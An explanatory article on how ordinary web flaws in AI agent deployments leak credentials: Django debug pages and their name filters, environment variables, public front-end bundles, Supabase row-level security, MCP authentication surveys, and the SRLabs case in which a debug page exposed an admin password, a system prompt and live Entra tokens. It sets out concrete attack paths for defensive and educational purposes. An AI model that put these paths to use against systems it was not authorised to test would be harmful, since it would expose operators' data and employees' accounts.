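# Conventional web-infrastructure flaws in AI agent deployments: exposed debug pages, environment variables and backend credentials

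## How an AI agent runs as a web application and where its credentials sit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, data and accounts, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. A typical agent is a company assistant that searches shared documents, looks up colleagues and books meetings. Most people reach such an agent through an ordinary web application, which has code in the visitor's browser, a server, a database and a store of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove the right to use a service). Web applications had well-known weaknesses long before language models were connected to them. Developers leave internal error pages switched on, put keys into files that every visitor downloads, or forget to require a login. In an agent's application, these mistakes can expose the agent's data, its instructions and the accounts connected to it.

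A conventional flaw is a weakness in ordinary web software or its configuration that would remain if the operator removed the model. An intruder may be able to exploit it without sending the model any input. A model-level attack works through the model's input, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent will read (prompt injection) or wording a request so that the model breaks its own rules (a jailbreak).

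### From the browser to the calendar and back

Suppose an employee opens the company's assistant and asks whether she is free to meet the auditors on Thursday.

The page she types into is the front end, the part of the application that the server sends to her browser. Developers write it in many source files, and a build tool packs these into one or a few compiled JavaScript files called the bundle. Compiled code is tedious to read, but the browser needs it to run the page, so anyone who can load the page can also save the bundle and search it. The front end should therefore hold only one sensitive credential, the session token that the employee received when she logged in and that identifies her on each request. It should not hold an API key, a long string that lets a program use a service at the key owner's expense. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers to keep such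 keys out of browsers and mobile apps and to route every request through their own server.

That server side is the backend. It holds the data, calls the model and stores the credentials. An address on it that accepts a particular kind of request is an endpoint, and an assistant will have several: one for new messages, others for past conversations, file uploads or the list of users. At each endpoint the backend should make two checks. Authentication establishes who is sending the request, and authorization establishes whether that person may do what the request asks for. Either can be missing on its own. If an endpoint authenticates without authorizing, any logged-in employee may be able to read a colleague's conversations; if it does neither, so may any stranger who finds the address. (Removing a button from the front end is no substitute, because people can send requests without using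 the page at all.)

Once the backend has accepted the question, it uses a database password to fetch the earlier conversation and adds the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Many web frameworks have a debug mode for development, in which an error produces a debug page with code, variables and settings. Many applications also have an admin panel, a set of web pages where staff manage users, keys and configuration.

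A small application would call the model provider directly with its own API key. Companies that run many applications may instead use an AI gateway, a server that passes requests on to several providers and holds the keys for all of them. LiteLLM, for example, gives applications a single address for more than 100 model providers, as well as for tools and other agents. Each application receives a "virtual key" with its own budget and list of permitted models, while the real provider keys stay on the gateway. This limits the damage if one application leaks its key, but it also makes the gateway more valuable to an attacker. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* describes a master key that administrators can use to create other keys. According to the setup instructions, operators can supply the master key as a setting alongside the address and password of the gateway's database.

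The request that reaches the provider can carry two credentials with different owners. In an example OpenAI documents for its Responses API, the interface through which programs call its models, the header contains the company's API key, which OpenAI uses to bill the company for the call. The tool description contains an OAuth token, a credential that lets an application act for a user within stated permissions, called scopes. Here it gives access to an employee's calendar. The calendar service issued the token after the employee approved the connection, so she never had to give the assistant her password. OpenAI does not store the token, so the application must send it with every request. This reduces what a leak at OpenAI could expose, but the company's backend must hold a token, or the means of obtaining one, for every employee who has connected an account. In a newer option, developers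 can attach a vault to OpenAI's agent service, and the vault supplies the credential that matches the tool's address.

The model now selects a calendar search, and the provider sends the call to an MCP server, which offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic published this protocol in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a server can run on the user's own machine, within the same trust boundary as the AI application, or on the network, where it needs the same authentication and access control as any other web application. A networked MCP server often has to check the credential that the agent presents and then present another to the service behind it.

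The calendar's reply travels back along the same path. The MCP server returns Thursday's events, the model uses them to write an answer, the backend stores the exchange, and the browser displays the one-sentence answer. If the operator also records each step in an outside logging service, the backend needs a key for that service too.

The scopes of the employee's token determine what it can do, and they can be broader than the task requires. OpenAI lists the scopes for its ready-made connectors, which it is retiring in favor of MCP servers. Searching Google Drive needs a read-only scope, but searching Gmail needs `gmail.modify`, which permits changes to the mailbox, even though every Gmail tool on OpenAI's list only searches or reads. The tool list restricts only the model, so a thief who copied the token could call Gmail directly and change the mailbox.

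### Why the secrets are in environment variables

The backend needs its passwords and keys when it starts. The source code is the easiest place to put them but a bad one, because developers copy code to laptops, share it with contractors and sometimes publish it. The standard advice against doing so is in *III. Config* (Wiggins, 2011), a chapter of The Twelve-Factor App, a guide to building web software. The chapter's test is whether a team could publish its code at any moment without compromising a credential. To pass it, the team keeps credentials in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system provides to a running program. The code then contains only a name, such as `OPENAI_API_KEY`, and each server has its own value for it.

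The same chapter warns that separate configuration files, though better than constants in code, are easy to commit to a shared repository by mistake. Many teams keep their environment variables in such a file, usually named `.env`, which reintroduces the risk. MCP servers carry the same risk because the application that launches them often reads their keys from a configuration file. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

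A team that never commits such a file keeps the values out of its code, but they are usually still plain text inside the running program. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains a standard catalog of software weaknesses, lists storing secrets this way as a weakness. According to *CWE-526*, other processes in the same execution context can read the variables, including child processes that don't need them, and the values can end up in messages, headers and log files. One of its examples is a content management system that displayed environment variables when it ran in debug mode.

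MITRE recommends encrypting the values or, failing that, using a properly protected configuration file. This differs from the Twelve-Factor advice because the two address different risks. Wiggins was concerned about code that leaves the company, and MITRE about a program that reveals its own settings while it runs. Environment variables help a good deal with the first risk but hardly at all with the second, and the running program is the part a stranger on the internet can reach. OpenAI's guidance addresses both risks. It recommends environment variables to keep keys out of repositories and, for production, a key management service, which stores keys encrypted and apart from the application. Agent developers often get only the first half of this advice, since many agent frameworks guide them to keep API keys as unencrypted environment variables, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape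 of Agentic AI* (2026).

### What an agent's backend holds

An ordinary website also has secrets, but not many. Roots' *Twelve-Factor WordPress App #3* lists the settings that a WordPress site should keep out of its code: four that describe the database and its login, and eight keys and salts that protect login sessions. An intruder with these could take over the site but reach little beyond it.

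LibreChat is an open-source AI assistant that organizations host themselves. The table groups the main secrets listed in LibreChat's *Environment Variables* and compares them with the WordPress list.

| Secret in LibreChat's settings | What it opens | On the WordPress list? |
|---|---|---|
| Database address with login | User accounts and conversations | Yes |
| Secrets that sign login sessions | Forged logins | Yes, in similar form |
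| Key that encrypts stored credentials | Credentials saved in the database | No |
| Master key of the search index | Text of messages and conversations | No |
| API keys for more than a dozen model providers | Model use at the operator's expense | No |
| Amazon and Google cloud credentials | Model services, and whatever else the operator permits | No |
| Keys for web search, code execution and automation | Paid services, and actions in connected applications | No |
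| GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket tokens | Pull requests and repositories | No |
| Keys for the trace-logging service | Records of prompts and answers | No |

Most of these settings are optional, and probably no operator fills in all of them. WordPress sites also gain keys as their owners add plugins, and an online shop with payment and shipping services would come closer to the longer list. The difference is therefore one of degree, but it exists because an assistant becomes more useful with each service it can reach, and nearly every such service requires a credential.

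LibreChat encrypts supported credentials before saving them in its database, which protects them if someone steals only the database. But the backend's environment can contain both the database login and the encryption key, so an intruder who reads that environment and can reach the database can decrypt the credentials. LibreChat's developers advise operators to keep permanent values in a secret manager, and the program will not start if its session-signing secrets match the sample values once published with it.

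Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) argue in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that secrets can spread further in an agent than in a conventional application, which confines them to a secrets manager and a few trusted processes. An agent also has conversation history, tool descriptions and execution traces, and a key that someone pastes into a chat or a system prompt may leave copies in each. The paper also points out that hosted agent platforms, where many customers configure their agents on one company's servers, concentrate all those customers' credentials in one place.

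### Static keys and OAuth tokens

How much an intruder gains from a stolen credential depends on its type. A static API key works for anyone who has it, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. The key's permissions tend to be coarse, often covering a whole account, and staff replace keys by hand at irregular intervals. OAuth tokens have scopes, and they expire soon when developers implement OAuth well. However, Ganesan notes that OAuth also issues bearer tokens by default, so anyone who steals one can use it.

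Developers cannot always avoid long-term API keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many MCP tools require them because the services behind the tools do not support OAuth.

The most cited figures on how often MCP servers use static keys or OAuth come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix; Ganesan, among others, repeats them. Skverer's team searched GitHub for open-source MCP servers, downloaded the README files of 5,205 repositories, and used a language model to classify the credential instructions in each. About 88% of the servers needed credentials to reach other services. About 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables.

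These numbers are less certain than they look. The language model read documentation rather than code, and it classified 26.4% of the servers as "unknown". About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real MCP server, which would put the base nearer 3,700 than the 5,200 in the study's title. The sample leaned toward popular projects, many of which people run on their own computers and never expose to the web. Astrix also sells products for managing such credentials. The "unknown" category is the largest of these gaps, but it would not change the main finding. Even if every server in it used OAuth, OAuth's share would rise to about 35%, well below the 53% with static credentials.

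Commercial products also allow static keys. Okta's *Threat Research* reports that three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, let administrators authorize them with a long-lived API key. Copilot then sends that key with every request to the connected service. The figure does not measure how many customers use this method.

Skverer's figures describe the credential that an MCP server presents to the calendar or document store behind it. Zhou and colleagues instead measured what servers require from the agents that call them. Of the 7,973 live servers they reached over the internet, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a static token or key. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 internet-facing servers in July 2026 and found 91.8% without OAuth, compared with roughly 70% in the larger study. Padilla searched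 more kinds of sources, including software registries and MCP directories, and neither set is a random sample, so the gap does not necessarily mean that practice got worse.

A server might hold a narrowly scoped OAuth token for a company's documents and still accept calls from anyone, which lets a stranger use the token without stealing it. Microsoft's security researchers found exposed MCP servers of roughly this kind, which ran their tools with the server's own rights instead of the caller's. Strangers could use them to reach ticketing systems, HR systems and private code repositories. The MCP specification has prescribed OAuth for authentication over the web since March 2025, but the protocol does not enforce it, so whoever deploys the server decides whether to require a login.

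## How debug pages, environment variables and front-end files leak secrets

The credentials in an agent's backend are plain text inside a running program, and one wrong setting can make that program send them to a stranger. A well-documented example is the debug page of Django, a widely used Python web framework. Django's source code is public, as is the bug tracker where its developers have argued about this page since at least 2013, so anyone can work out which secrets a visitor would see and why.

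### From an error to Django's debug page

Suppose the company assistant runs on Django, and the calendar service fails when the employee asks about Thursday. The function that called the calendar raises an exception, which is Python's way of signaling an error. If no other code handles the exception, Django sends the browser a short public error page, or a debug page if the `DEBUG` setting is on. It sends the debug page to whoever made the request, without checking whether that person is a developer.

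Django's *debug.py* builds the page. It collects the stack trace, the function calls that were under way when the error occurred. For each call, the page can show nearby source code and the function's local variables, the values it was working with at that moment. If one error led to another, the code also includes the calls from the earlier errors. It shortens a variable only after 4,096 characters, so any ordinary key would fit, and so would many system prompts.

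In an online shop, the local variables shown on a debug page might be an order number and a delivery address. In an agent, the function that calls the model needs the system prompt and the conversation, and the function that calls the calendar needs the employee's OAuth token. An error in either function could put those values on the debug page.

The code also collects the request's cookies, form fields and `request.META`, a dictionary of the request's headers and some details about the server. Finally, it collects every application setting whose name is in capitals. A visitor can see all this by causing one unhandled error anywhere in the application, even one that doesn't involve the model.

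### How the environment gets onto the page

Environment variables can reach the debug page through the settings. Django's *Deployment checklist* suggests that developers load the application's secret key from an environment variable. Many teams load their other credentials the same way. Each value then appears among the settings, under the name the developers gave it.

They can also arrive through `request.META`, which is less obvious. Under WSGI, the standard interface between Python web applications and their servers, the server gives the application a dictionary describing each request. Django uses this dictionary as `request.META`, and some servers add the whole process environment to it. In 2014, a developer named Daniel Hahler reported that runserver, Django's own development server, and uWSGI, which many companies use in production, both did so. When Hahler, in *test.Client*, asked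 Django's developers to copy this behavior in their testing tool, Tim Graham checked the standard and found that a server may include environment variables but does not have to.

Hahler was right about runserver. It builds on *wsgiref*, a module in Python's standard library, and the module's documentation confirms that its handlers copy the environment into every request's dictionary by default. The module also has a handler for CGI, an older way of connecting programs to web servers, and that handler takes its request data from the process environment itself.

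Current uWSGI code does not support the claim. In version 2.0.31, *wsgi_subhandler.c* fills the dictionary with the variables that arrive with the request and some entries of its own, but does not copy the process environment. A copy of related uWSGI code on Gemfury, a package host, creates the dictionary empty. According to uWSGI's *WSGI env behaviour policies*, the server then either clears it after each request or makes a new one. An older version of Gunicorn, another common production server, is also hosted on Gemfury and builds its dictionary from fixed entries and request data. The uWSGI of 2014 may have behaved differently, and an operator can still configure the web server in front of uWSGI to pass a secret with each request.

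With these servers, the whole environment should appear in `request.META` only if a team has put runserver on the internet. Django's checklist warns against this and, separately, against debug mode in production. The two mistakes probably often occur together, because a new Django project has debug mode on and most tutorials start it with runserver. With debug mode off, Django does not work at all without a suitable list of allowed host names, and images and style sheets need a separate setup. A developer who runs into these problems can fix them fastest by turning debug mode back on.

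A team that uses Gunicorn but leaves debug mode on avoids the copy in `request.META`. The settings are still on the page.

### A filter that checks names

Before printing the settings and `request.META`, Django replaces a value with asterisks if its name contains API, AUTH, TOKEN, KEY, SECRET, PASS, SIGNATURE or HTTP_COOKIE, in upper or lower case. The filter does not examine the text of the value, so it misses a password whose name contains none of these terms.

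| Variable | Matching term | What the visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| `OPENAI_API_KEY` | API and KEY | Asterisks |
| `DATABASE_URL` | None | The database's address, often with user name and password |
| `ADMIN_USERNAME` | None | The administrator's login name |
| `ADMIN_USER_PWD` | None | The administrator's password |

The filter misses `PWD`, which people read as "password", because it does not contain the letters PASS. It also misses `DATABASE_URL`, a common name for a single string that combines the database's location with its login. Django's usual configuration stores the database password in its own entry named `PASSWORD`, which the filter masks because it also checks names inside nested settings. One debug page can therefore hide the database password in one place and print it in another.

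For an agent, this protects the wrong credential, because the database login and the administrator's password can give access to far more than the model provider's key does. In a deployment that the security company SRLabs examined, a path to an employee directory started at a debug page.

Django has extended the filter in response to individual complaints. Before version 3.1, released in 2020, the filter covered the settings but not `request.META`, so a debug page under runserver could print an environment variable in full even if its name contained SECRET. In *Passwords in env variables should be hidden on debug page*, galt described how this undermined the advice, given in hundreds of blog posts, to move passwords into environment variables. Developers who followed it put their passwords into a part of the page that Django did not filter.

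According to Django's *Error reporting*, the list of filtered terms in version 3.1 had six entries and lacked HTTP_COOKIE and AUTH. Bidart proposed a change in *SafeExceptionReporterFilter should filter settings and headers such as HTTP_AUTHORIZATION* after a user noticed that error reports included the Authorization header, which carries a session token in many applications. Django added AUTH in version 5.2, so applications on older versions still have a list without it.

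### Protections that debug mode switches off

Django does not apply the name filter to local variables or form fields. If the function that failed had copied an API key into a local variable, the key can appear as asterisks among the settings but in full in the stack trace.

Django developers can mark variables and form fields as sensitive with `sensitive_variables` and `sensitive_post_parameters`. Both work only while `DEBUG` is off, so they hide the values in the error reports that Django emails to a production site's administrators, but not on the debug page. The reason given in a source code comment is that "If DEBUG is True then your site is not safe anyway."

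In *Database password visible on debug page*, bytej4ck (2024) reported that when a MySQL server was unreachable, Django's debug page showed the database password among the local variables of the function that tried to connect. An attacker might not have to cause this error, since databases fail on their own. In the discussion, titled *Database password visible on debug page in local variable*, Natalia Bidart reproduced the problem and accepted the ticket with reservations, because Django had always described its filtering as best-effort. Another participant, Baha Sdtbekov, pointed out that a mistaken call to one of Django's cryptographic functions can reveal the application's secret key in the same way.

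Bidart suggested marking the connection details with `sensitive_variables`. In April 2025 a patch still needed tests and improvement. Because the marker has no effect in debug mode, it would remove the password from the emailed reports but not from the page that bytej4ck had complained about. To remove it there, Django's developers would also have to change when the filter is active.

Dalang (2025), in *Improve default error reports filtering*, found that debug pages showed users' passwords in plain text after an error during login. Django's security team did not consider this a vulnerability, because nobody should run debug mode in production and a user would see only their own password. The second reason holds for a login form but not for a database password or a system prompt, which belong to the operator and would appear to any visitor who triggered the right error. Dalang also argued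 that masking less important values gives developers a false sense of security. Boyce, in *AdminSite views (such as login) leak sensitive POST data*, accepted a narrower version of the ticket as a bug.

### Should a debug page be safe?

Showing everything on a debug page has some merit. In Django's *MultiValueDictKeyError leaks sensitive POST data* (2013), a developer called it very frustrating when a debugging tool hides information you need. During development, the people who type the password and see it on the page are all on the team, so masking it would slow the work and protect nobody.

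The main dispute was over ticket 23004, *Cleanse entries from request.META in debug views*, in which Hahler asked Django to mask environment variables. Markus Holtermann thought a small patch was enough because the debug page should never appear in production. Daniel Maxson, who was working on a larger patch, answered that developers should assume it will appear there at some point. He also described risks that remain when the public site is configured correctly. A company may leave debug mode on in an internal application, where a malicious insider can use it, or a team may reuse credentials on the staging server where it tests changes. (Company assistants are often internal applications.) In a later ticket, galt mentioned people who briefly enable debug mode in production to solve an urgent problem.

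Holtermann did not think a longer list of names would solve this. He gave the example of `HTTP_PROXY`, which can contain a password, but hiding every name with HTTP in it would make the page much less useful. He concluded that the "only safe approach is not showing variables in the first place." The table above supports him, since a list of forbidden names contains only those somebody has thought of, and teams invent their own variable names.

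Carlton Gibson, who reviewed the patches, noted that the code behind the debug page also builds Django's emailed error reports. He chose the larger patch, which masks `request.META` and lets each project define its own filter. Developers closed the ticket in 2020, about six years after Hahler opened it. The variables stayed on the page, and each project became responsible for masking those whose names the default filter misses. Django's *How to manage error reporting* now warns that it is "nearly impossible to guarantee" that no sensitive data will leak into a report, and advises showing reports only to trusted team members.

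Django's filter still did not remove credentials from addresses such as `DATABASE_URL`. In *Should SafeExceptionReporterFilter cleanse setting keys whose name matches "URL" in part, too?*, Pipping offered to write code that would remove the user name and password from any address and leave the rest visible. Gibson declined because projects need any number of such additions and Django cannot add them all.

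About five years later Pipping tried again, after finding a site where the gap mattered. According to *Django security hardenings that are not happening*, the site used Redis, a fast database, for its background jobs and cache, and Redis accepted connections from the whole internet. The address and login were in a setting named `CELERY_BROKER_URL`, which the filter does not mask, so a visitor could make one of the site's pages crash and read the login on the debug page. An attacker could have used that login to write to the cache. Django restores cached objects with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads, so the attacker could then have taken over the server. The site has since fixed its debug setting, and Pipping does not report that anyone carried out the attack.

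Nobody at the site knew that debug mode was on. Environment variables are always text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, even the word "False". A developer who sets `DEBUG` to `False` in the environment but forgets to convert the text before passing it to Django therefore turns debug mode on. Pipping asked Django to accept only Boolean values for this setting, but Django's developers declined that too.

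Pipping acknowledges that fixing any single fault would have stopped the attack. A default filter can be worth improving even though the maintainers are right that none can be complete. One more term in the list would have kept this login out of the settings on the page, though it would also have hidden some harmless addresses from developers. Agent backends may well use the same arrangement, because a model can take several minutes to finish a task and a job queue lets it continue in the background.

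### Flask, Laravel and Spring Boot

Flask, another Python framework, uses a debug page from a library called Werkzeug. This page does not list environment variables, but it offers a Python console at each step of the stack trace. To use the console, a visitor needs a PIN, which Werkzeug prints in the server's log. Anyone who gets past the PIN can run code on the server and read every variable, so an exposed Werkzeug page can be worse than an exposed Django page.

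Laravel, a PHP framework, usually reads its debug setting from the project's `.env` file. Its older error pages could list environment variables and, like Django's, relied on a list of names to hide. In 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw in Ignition, the component that then produced Laravel's error page. The flaw let visitors run code on vulnerable sites in debug mode without logging in.

The Actuator component of Spring Boot, a Java framework, gives operators endpoints for monitoring a running application. If the operator exposes them without a login, a visitor can use them without having to cause an error. One endpoint returns the configuration, including environment variables, and another returns a copy of the program's memory. Recent versions expose only a basic health check over the web by default. Spring Boot used to decide which configuration values to mask from the names of the settings,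 but since version 3.0 it masks all values unless the operator configures it otherwise. This is close to what Holtermann recommended, and developers can still see the names, which are often enough to find a configuration error. However, the copy of the memory contains the same secrets unmasked.

### Other ways to read the environment

An outsider can also get environment variables from a server with debug mode off, most simply by downloading the `.env` file. A web server sends the files in one folder, the document root, to anyone who requests them. Laravel projects have a separate `public` folder for this purpose, and the `.env` file is outside it. If an operator makes the whole project folder the document root, the server may send `.env` like any image or style sheet. The operator may not notice, because the server still runs PHP files instead of sending their text, so the site can keep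 working normally.

Bugs that let a visitor read files have the same effect even if the document root is correct. An assistant that lets employees download their uploaded documents may take the file name from the request. If the backend does not check that the file is inside the upload folder, a visitor can request other files the application can read, including `.env`. A team without a `.env` file may still be exposed, because Linux also makes each process's starting environment available as a file that the process can normally open.

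An intruder who can run code inside the backend can read secrets from its environment variables without finding a file. Every part of a program can read these variables, including third-party libraries. Child processes normally inherit a copy, as MITRE warns, and agent backends often start other programs, such as a local MCP server or a tool that runs code for the model. Unless the developer passes a reduced set of variables, a tool that needs only a weather service's key may also receive the database password.

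These routes need different defenses. A secret manager keeps credentials out of `.env`, so a misconfigured document root exposes less. But the program still has to load each credential into memory to use it, and a debug page can then show it as a local variable.

### What the front end reveals by design

The secrets described so far were on the server, and a visitor could get them only if something went wrong. The front end is public from the start. A backend address in the bundle is normal, because the browser needs it to send the employee's question. Nobody can hide the address from her anyway, since her browser's developer tools show every request it makes.

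The front end of many agents is a single-page application, which loads once and then changes what it displays without fetching whole new pages. *Your Login Page Is Lying*, a blog post by the security company Praetorian, explains that even a bare login page can come with the code for the entire application. This bundle of code may contain endpoint addresses, data structures and admin panel pages, which visitors receive before they log in. Server-side rendering reveals less because the server prepares each page and sends only that page's HTML. Developers can also split the bundle so that the browser loads the admin panel only when someone opens it, but strangers can usually download those pieces too.

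Compiled code is long and hard to read, which used to offer a little protection. Adam Crosser, who wrote Praetorian's post, gave a client's bundle to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mapped the application's pages, endpoints and login logic within a few minutes.

A list of endpoints is harmless if the backend checks every request. Crosser reports that Praetorian repeatedly found applications in which only the front end required a login, while the backend returned data to anyone who knew the address format. In another case, the client's backend was behind a gateway that checked logins correctly. During testing, Claude sent a request that caused an error, and the reply included a stack trace with the internal host name of the function behind the gateway. That function was directly reachable from the internet and did not check logins. The endpoint in the bundle and the host name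 in the error message each looked like a minor disclosure, but together they allowed open access by bypassing the gateway.

Crosser calls such gaps "disturbingly common" but gives no count, and Praetorian sells the testing service he describes. He also reports that Claude once mistakenly flagged a serious flaw because an endpoint returned data without a login. The data was a public product catalog, and missing authentication is a flaw only if the data should be private.

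### How a build tool publishes a key

Unlike an address, a credential in the bundle gives whoever copies it access. Developers sometimes type a key directly into front-end code. Crosser expects this to become more common as people build applications with language models, since a model may write a key into the code if the developer's prompt contains it. A key can also enter the bundle through an environment variable, which surprises developers who believe that such variables stay on the server.

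The browser cannot read the server's environment, so if front-end code refers to an environment variable, the build tool must replace the reference with the variable's value when it creates the bundle. To prevent accidents, common tools do this only for names with a special prefix. Next.js, a framework for sites built with React, uses `NEXT_PUBLIC_`, and the build tool Vite uses `VITE_`. If a developer names a variable `NEXT_PUBLIC_OPENAI_API_KEY`, the key therefore appears as readable text in the bundle wherever front-end code refers to it. Without the prefix, the key stays out of the bundle unless the developer overrides the default.

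The prefix works well as long as developers know what it means. A developer who tries to call the model directly from the browser will find that the key is missing there. Adding the prefix fixes the error but also gives the key to every visitor. The correct fix is to route the call through the backend, which takes longer.

Renaming the variable afterwards does not undo the leak. The tool copied the value into the old bundle at build time, and copies of that bundle can remain in browsers, in caches and with anyone who saved the file. The owner has to revoke the key and create a new one. The same is true if the variable was correct on the server but a developer built the bundle on their own machine with a different `.env` file.

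A source map can reveal somewhat more than the compiled bundle. It connects each position in the bundle to the original source code so that developers can understand errors, and it often contains the original front-end files, with their comments and readable names. The compiler normally removes comments and unused code from the bundle, so a key in an old comment may appear only in the source map. A front-end source map does not contain the server's environment or make a protected endpoint accessible. It mainly saves an attacker time. Teams that need source maps for error tracking can upload them privately to the tracking service and leave them off the public site.

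### Publishable database keys

Some keys are supposed to be in the bundle. Services such as Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, let the front end query the database directly, so a small team does not have to write an endpoint for every table. The front end identifies the project with a publishable key. The presence of this key in a bundle is not a leak, so a scanner report of it is not useful by itself.

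The key is safe only if the database restricts which rows each person can see, which PostgreSQL calls row-level security. For a table of conversations, a developer can write a policy that allows access to a row only if its owner is the logged-in user. When the employee's browser requests all conversations, the database then returns only hers, and a stranger who sends the same request with only the publishable key gets none. If row-level security is on but a table has no policy, ordinary users get no rows from it, so forgetting the policy breaks the application instead of exposing the data.

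If row-level security is off and the service makes the table available through its public interface, the key may let anyone read every row and perhaps change rows too. A flaw of this kind exposed the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because the front end may request only the current user's conversations and display them correctly, even though the database would return everyone's conversations to a visitor who left out that filter.

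Supabase projects also have a secret backend key that bypasses row-level security. If this key were included in a front-end bundle, anyone who found it could access every table. Row-level security policies can also be too permissive. If a policy grants access to every logged-in user and anyone can create an account, a stranger can get that access by signing up.

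## The SRLabs case: from a debug page to an employee directory

In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI Agent* (SRLabs *Research Blog*, March 16, 2026), Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how researchers at the security company SRLabs (Security Research Labs) got from a large company's public AI assistant to that company's employee directory without attacking the model. Press reports that someone had hacked an AI agent of the consulting firm McKinsey in two hours prompted the researchers to look at a similar system. They call their work a routine review and do not say whether the company had asked for it.

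The SRLabs researchers also do not name the company, so outsiders cannot check the details, and no known statement from the company confirms or corrects them. SRLabs sells security tests, and the post ends by offering them to firms that are deploying AI assistants. The researchers say they reported the flaws promptly and that the company has fixed them.

### From a JavaScript file to the administrator's password

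The researchers started with the front end, where a JavaScript file contained the backend's address. This is normal, and it gave them only a place to send requests. The address was useful only if the backend accepted connections from the open internet.

They then sent a malformed request to one endpoint. The backend failed to process it and returned Django's debug page. Debug mode had to be on for this, in an application that was already in public use. The endpoint also had to start processing a request from someone who had not logged in. If the backend had rejected strangers before reading the rest of the request, this particular error would not have occurred. (Another might have, since at least the login endpoint has to accept requests from people who have not yet logged in.)

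According to Rehme and colleagues, the debug page listed every endpoint, including undocumented internal ones, and showed the full system prompt. They point out that a system prompt can help someone plan a model-level attack, because it often describes the rules the model should follow and how the application works. They did not need the prompt, because the page also showed two environment variables, `ADMIN_USERNAME` and `ADMIN_USER_PWD`, which contained the login for Django's admin panel.

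The password was on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords, and the admin panel did not limit login attempts, so the researchers could probably have guessed it. They got in through the debug page instead, but closing that page would not have secured the panel.

### What the admin panel allowed

The login worked because the panel was also reachable from the internet, did not require a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and still used the password stored in the environment. A password stored this way can be out of date. Setup scripts often read the variable only once, to create the first administrator account, so if someone later changes the password in the panel, the environment still contains the old one.

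Django generates an admin panel where staff can list and edit each kind of database record that the developers register. In the assistant's panel, the researchers could read every conversation and open every file that users had uploaded. They could also create, change and delete accounts, and alter permission groups and login session data.

They could also change the agent's configuration, including its personas, model parameters and behavior settings. An intruder could have used these pages to edit the assistant's instructions directly and change how it answered everyone in the company. An attacker using the chat window would have to get past those instructions to influence even one answer.

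The researchers say they could do all this, but they do not report changing or deleting anything. They also do not say how many conversations they read.

The researchers could also see the assistant's access and usage logs through the panel, but they published none of them and do not say whether they looked for earlier intruders or how long debug mode had been on. An earlier break-in would have been easy because anyone could open the debug page and the password was so common, but no public evidence shows whether one happened.

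### Live tokens in plain text

Until this point, the researchers controlled only one application. They got further with OAuth tokens that the admin panel displayed in plain text. The tokens belonged to the assistant's users and came from Microsoft Entra ID, the service the company's employees use to log in to its applications. The researchers think the assistant saved the tokens as part of its company-account login feature.

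An application can store hashes of its own users' passwords instead of the passwords themselves. A hash is a scrambled version that the application can use to check a password, but that nobody can easily turn back into the original. This does not work for an OAuth token, because the application has to present the original token to another service. The developers could still have encrypted the tokens in the database, as LibreChat does with supported credentials. They could also have left them off the admin pages, because an administrator does not need to read them to manage accounts.

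The tokens also had to be current, and Rehme and colleagues report that they were. Entra access tokens usually expire after 60 to 90 minutes, so an old copy of the database might contain only expired ones, but someone with access to the live panel can wait for the next employee to log in. Rehme and colleagues do not say in the post whether the panel also contained refresh tokens, which last much longer and let an application obtain new access tokens.

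### What the scopes permitted

The researchers decoded one token and found the scopes `User.Read`, `User.ReadBasic.All` and `User.Read.All`. Decoding it required no further credential because such a token lists its scopes in readable form. These scopes are permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access data in Microsoft's cloud services, including an organization's user directory. The table follows Microsoft's descriptions of the three scopes for an application acting on behalf of a logged-in user.

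| Scope | What the application can read | Does an administrator have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| `User.Read` | The user's own profile, and the company's name and internet domains | No |
| `User.ReadBasic.All` | Other users' names, email addresses, photos and account identifiers | No |
| `User.Read.All` | Other users' full profiles, with their managers and the people who report to them | Yes |

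A stolen token with only the `User.Read` permission would have revealed the profile of the employee it belonged to. `User.Read.All` extended that access to the profiles of everyone in the directory.

Employees can already look up colleagues and follow the chain of managers in Outlook, but only an administrator can give an application the same view. Microsoft explains that it requires this approval because the scope includes the organization's hierarchy. An attacker who obtained the hierarchy could send an employee a phishing email that seemed to come from her manager or her manager's manager.

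If the company's directory followed this rule, an administrator must have approved `User.Read.All` for the assistant. So although the exposed debug page was surely an accident, someone probably chose the tokens' reach deliberately. That choice may have been reasonable, because an assistant that answers questions about who reports to whom would need this scope. Microsoft describes the narrower `User.ReadBasic.All` as enough for an application that lets people pick a colleague from a list. The researchers do not say what this assistant used `User.Read.All` for.

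The scopes also suggest that the token carried the rights of a logged-in user. Microsoft Graph has application permissions, which let a program act on its own, and delegated permissions, which let it act for a logged-in user. `User.Read` exists only as a delegated permission, so the decoded token was almost certainly delegated. According to Microsoft, an application with delegated permissions can access only what the user can access. That limit offered little protection here, because ordinary employees can normally read the whole directory. Unless the company had restricted what its staff could look up, an ordinary employee's token would have been enough.

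To confirm that the token worked, the researchers sent Graph one sample request and received complete profile data. Graph accepted the request because anyone who holds a bearer token can use it. The company's tenant, its separate directory within Entra, contained millions of employee accounts. These include former employees, so the current workforce may be much smaller.

Given what `User.Read.All` permits, all those profiles were presumably accessible, but the researchers do not report downloading the directory. The teaser on SRLabs' blog index refers to an Entra ID "dump", which the post does not support.

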